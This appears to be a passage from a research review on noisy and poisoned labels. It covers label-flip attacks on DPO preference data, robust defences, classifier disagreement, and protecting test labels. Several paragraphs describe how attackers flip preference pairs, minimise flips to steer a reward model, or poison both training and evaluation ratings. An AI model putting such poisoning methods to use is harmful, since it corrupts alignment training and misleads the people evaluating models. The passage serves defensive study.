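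Recent experiments that flip preference labels use different clean references, and some let another model judge the answers. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) flipped training preferences with a set probability and measured the average score a reward model gave the trained model's answers. At high noise, its method beat both standard DPO and an earlier robust version. The best setting depended on the amount of noise.

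In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences for safe answers, with and without added label flips. They report that their method improved on standard DPO and several robust versions of it, especially with the added flips. They used GPT-4.1 mini to choose between pairs of answers and two safety classifiers to count unsafe ones. They call the share of unsafe answers "attack success rate", though this measure does not involve triggers.

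The two classifiers often disagreed. One labelled 73.3% of the answers from an untuned Pythia model unsafe, and the other labelled 26.9% unsafe. They also ranked the top two methods for Llama-3-8B in opposite orders, with differences of about 0.1 points. The score therefore depends heavily on which classifier the researchers choose.

Even when no labels were deliberately flipped, a version of DPO that corrects for an assumed flip rate had a win rate of 82.1% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 69.2% for standard DPO. This may be because the original labels contain many errors, or the corrected loss may help for some other reason.

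Other experiments use a model trained on the original labels as the reference. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) flipped a share of the labels in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and compared each trained model's answers with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the defence did as well as training without flips.

In the same paper's simulations, its method had a slightly lower error than a rival designed for noisy labels when every method was tuned on clean validation data. One setting reversed between 27% and 85% of the flipped labels when the flips were clear-cut, but it estimated the underlying preferences no better than a more cautious setting. Counting the labels a defence repairs is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model it produces.

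In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an attacker who chooses up to *K* preference pairs and flips their labels, against a defender with no clean validation data. They measure how far the defended model ends up from a reference DPO model trained on all the original labels.

They analyse a simplified language model in which flipping a pair's label changes the training gradient by a fixed amount, proportional to the distance between the two answers' features. The defender can calculate this amount without knowing which label is correct. One defence removes the *K* pairs with the largest potential effect, and another gives such pairs less weight.

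Their bound on the difference from clean training has one part for the flips that survive the defence and another for the useful data it removes, so the defence has a drawback even when nobody attacks. In their experiments on three preference datasets, removing pairs helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-impact pairs.

A reference model trained on the original labels inherits their mistakes. If a defence ignores some of those mistakes, the defended model will differ more from the reference and get a worse distance score, even though it may have improved. A win rate doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the judge.

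*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calculates the fewest preference flips needed to steer a reward model to an attacker's chosen target. Its method can also reduce the number of flips in an existing poisoned dataset while producing the same reward model. Preference experiments that count an attacker's flips may therefore overstate how many the attacker needs.

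### Remedies and their limits

Taking a majority vote of three annotators halved the error rate in CIFAR-10N, from 18% to 9%. If the annotators had made independent mistakes, spread evenly over the wrong classes, voting would have left only about 6%. People tend to make the same mistakes on difficult images, and more votes don't correct shared mistakes. Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that, for fine-grained categories such as similar species, one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd labels.

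Evaluators can also record how annotators disagreed instead of keeping only the majority label. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes new annotations for four datasets, which give each object a probability for every class. Annotators can also choose "can't solve". For preference data, if 70% of annotators chose the first answer, an evaluator could record that share and test whether a reward model gives the first answer a probability of about 70%.

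Adjudication, in which experts discuss the cases they disagree on, gives better labels but takes longer. In Northcutt and colleagues' expert review, at least two experts saw each image. They initially agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest together. They spent 67 seconds per label, compared with 5 seconds for the paid workers. At that speed, one expert would need about 930 hours to review the ImageNet validation set once. It is more practical to adjudicate a random subset, to estimate the error rate, and the cases on which the models under comparison disagree.

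Label-error detection helps find more wrong labels on a limited budget. On ImageNet, flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to have a wrong label as unflagged ones. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* found that no detection method was best in every setting. The most consistent method averaged a model's predicted probabilities over all training epochs, then measured how far the given label's average was below that of the most probable other label.

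Using a model to find wrong test labels can bias a comparison, because people check the labels that the model flags. The problem is worse in poisoning research, where the same methods also serve as defences. If an evaluator cleans the test set with Confident Learning and then tests Confident Learning as a defence, the defence may do well partly because the same method was used to select which test labels to check.

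Multimodal language models can help people find errors that other checks miss. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to review images on which GPT-4o disagreed with their new labels. Without knowing which suggestion came from GPT-4o, the annotators adopted or added its answer in about half of the cases. They kept their own label in the rest, so GPT-4o could not have replaced the annotators.

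Once corrected labels exist, reporting scores on both the original and the corrected labels takes little extra work. It keeps results comparable with older papers and shows which rankings depend on the corrections. Authors also need to state how they score inputs with no valid label. Kisel and colleagues counted every prediction on such images as correct, which added 4.3 points to every model's score on the 625 classes they relabelled. Volkov and colleagues left such images out.

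### When the attacker can reach the test labels

An attacker can do far more damage to a test set than random mistakes can. An attacker can erase defence A's 40-review lead by changing only 20 of the 2,000 test labels, all on reviews that A gets right and B gets wrong. Each change removes one correct answer from A's count and adds one to B's. Twenty random changes would shrink the lead by less than one review on average.

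Majority voting offers some protection if the evaluator assigns workers at random. If 10% of the workers are malicious and three workers label each review, the attacker has a majority on about 2.8% of reviews. If A alone is right on 100 reviews, the attacker has a majority on about three of them, far fewer than the 20 needed. The protection disappears if workers can choose which reviews to label.

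Automated detection is less reliable here, since a detector trained on poisoned labels may pass labels that fit the attacker's pattern and flag the correct ones. Reporting scores on both the original and corrected labels doesn't help if the attacker also took part in the corrections. A developer who splits one poisoned dataset into training and test sets gives the attacker access to both, as in the horror-film example.

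The most direct protection is to get the test labels from people who had no part in labelling the training data, and to restrict who can change the test labels afterwards. For preference labels, this means the evaluator needs raters whose ratings weren't used in training. If the same users rate a chatbot's answers for both training and evaluation, an attacker among them can train it to give bad answers and then rate those answers highly in the evaluation.
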